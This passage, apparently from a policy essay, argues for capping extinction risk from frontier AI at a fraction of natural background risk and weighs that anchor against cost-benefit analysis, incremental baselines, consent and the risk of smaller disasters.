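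The comparison also makes the limit easier to understand. Few people can picture how small a risk of 1 in 10 million is, but they can compare it with natural risks if it is described as "a tenth of the risk from asteroids, volcanoes and everything else in nature". The comparison also lets the public see when a company asks for a higher limit.

The natural rate stays roughly constant as AI improves, unlike other baselines. Ziosi and colleagues report that frontier AI developers increasingly judge a new model by how much risk it adds to a baseline, which may be the developer's own previous model or a competitor's. Each increase can look small while the total keeps growing, which they call a "boiling frog" dynamic. If each generation were allowed to raise the total risk by a tenth, 25 generations could raise it to almost eleven times its starting level.

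Perhaps the greatest advantage of a natural limit is that it doesn't depend on promised benefits, so a company would gain nothing by exaggerating them. A regulator who weighs costs against benefits has to estimate both, and much of the information about benefits comes from companies that want approval. A company could argue for a large risk by promising to cure most cancers, and nobody could check the promise until after the risk was taken. Ziosi and colleagues consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to safety-critical decisions under great uncertainty.

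### What the anchor leaves out

A limit that ignores benefits can also make extinction more likely. Suppose that a system poses an extinction risk of 1 in 100 million a year, ten times its limit, but helps doctors contain new diseases and so cuts the natural risk by 1 in 10 million a year. The limit would forbid the system even though humanity would be safer with it. A regulator could subtract the reduction from the system's risk, but would then have to judge companies' promises again.

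Koessler and colleagues describe how maritime regulators accounted for benefits. The regulators calculated how much benefit aviation provides for each death it causes, using airline revenue as the measure of benefit, and applied the same ratio to shipping. Revenue would be a poor measure for AI, because much of the value of a scientific discovery goes to people who never pay for it.

**Consent.** Regulators sometimes treat a risk as acceptable because the people exposed to it have agreed to take it. Others look at the risks people accept in ordinary activities such as driving. Natural extinction risk doesn't fit either approach, because nobody chose it and governments pay for asteroid surveys to reduce it. People's living with a danger they can't escape isn't evidence that they would agree to a company adding to it. Kent made the same objection to the asteroid test.

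Consent is harder to obtain for AI than for a nuclear plant. US nuclear limits apply to people within 1 mile of a plant for individual risk and within 50 miles for risk to society. Those people can vote for the government that licenses the plant, and some can move away. An extinction risk from AI falls on everyone, including people in countries with no AI companies and no say over the regulators who set the limit. Even a national regulator with more legitimacy than any company would be choosing for the rest of the world.

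A system could meet the extinction limit easily and still be very dangerous because of the smaller disasters it might cause. If it had a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that killed a million people, it would kill 1,000 people a year on average, compared with 8 for a system at the extinction limit.

Using historical rates to set limits for smaller disasters would allow more risk. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* finds that disasters killing at least 1% of humanity within a decade have occurred about once every 50 years since 1500. Limiting AI to a tenth of that rate would allow a 1 in 500 chance each year of killing 80 million people, or 160,000 deaths a year on average. Some of those disasters were wars, so the natural rate would be lower, but the frequency of famines in history is not a good reason to let AI cause them.
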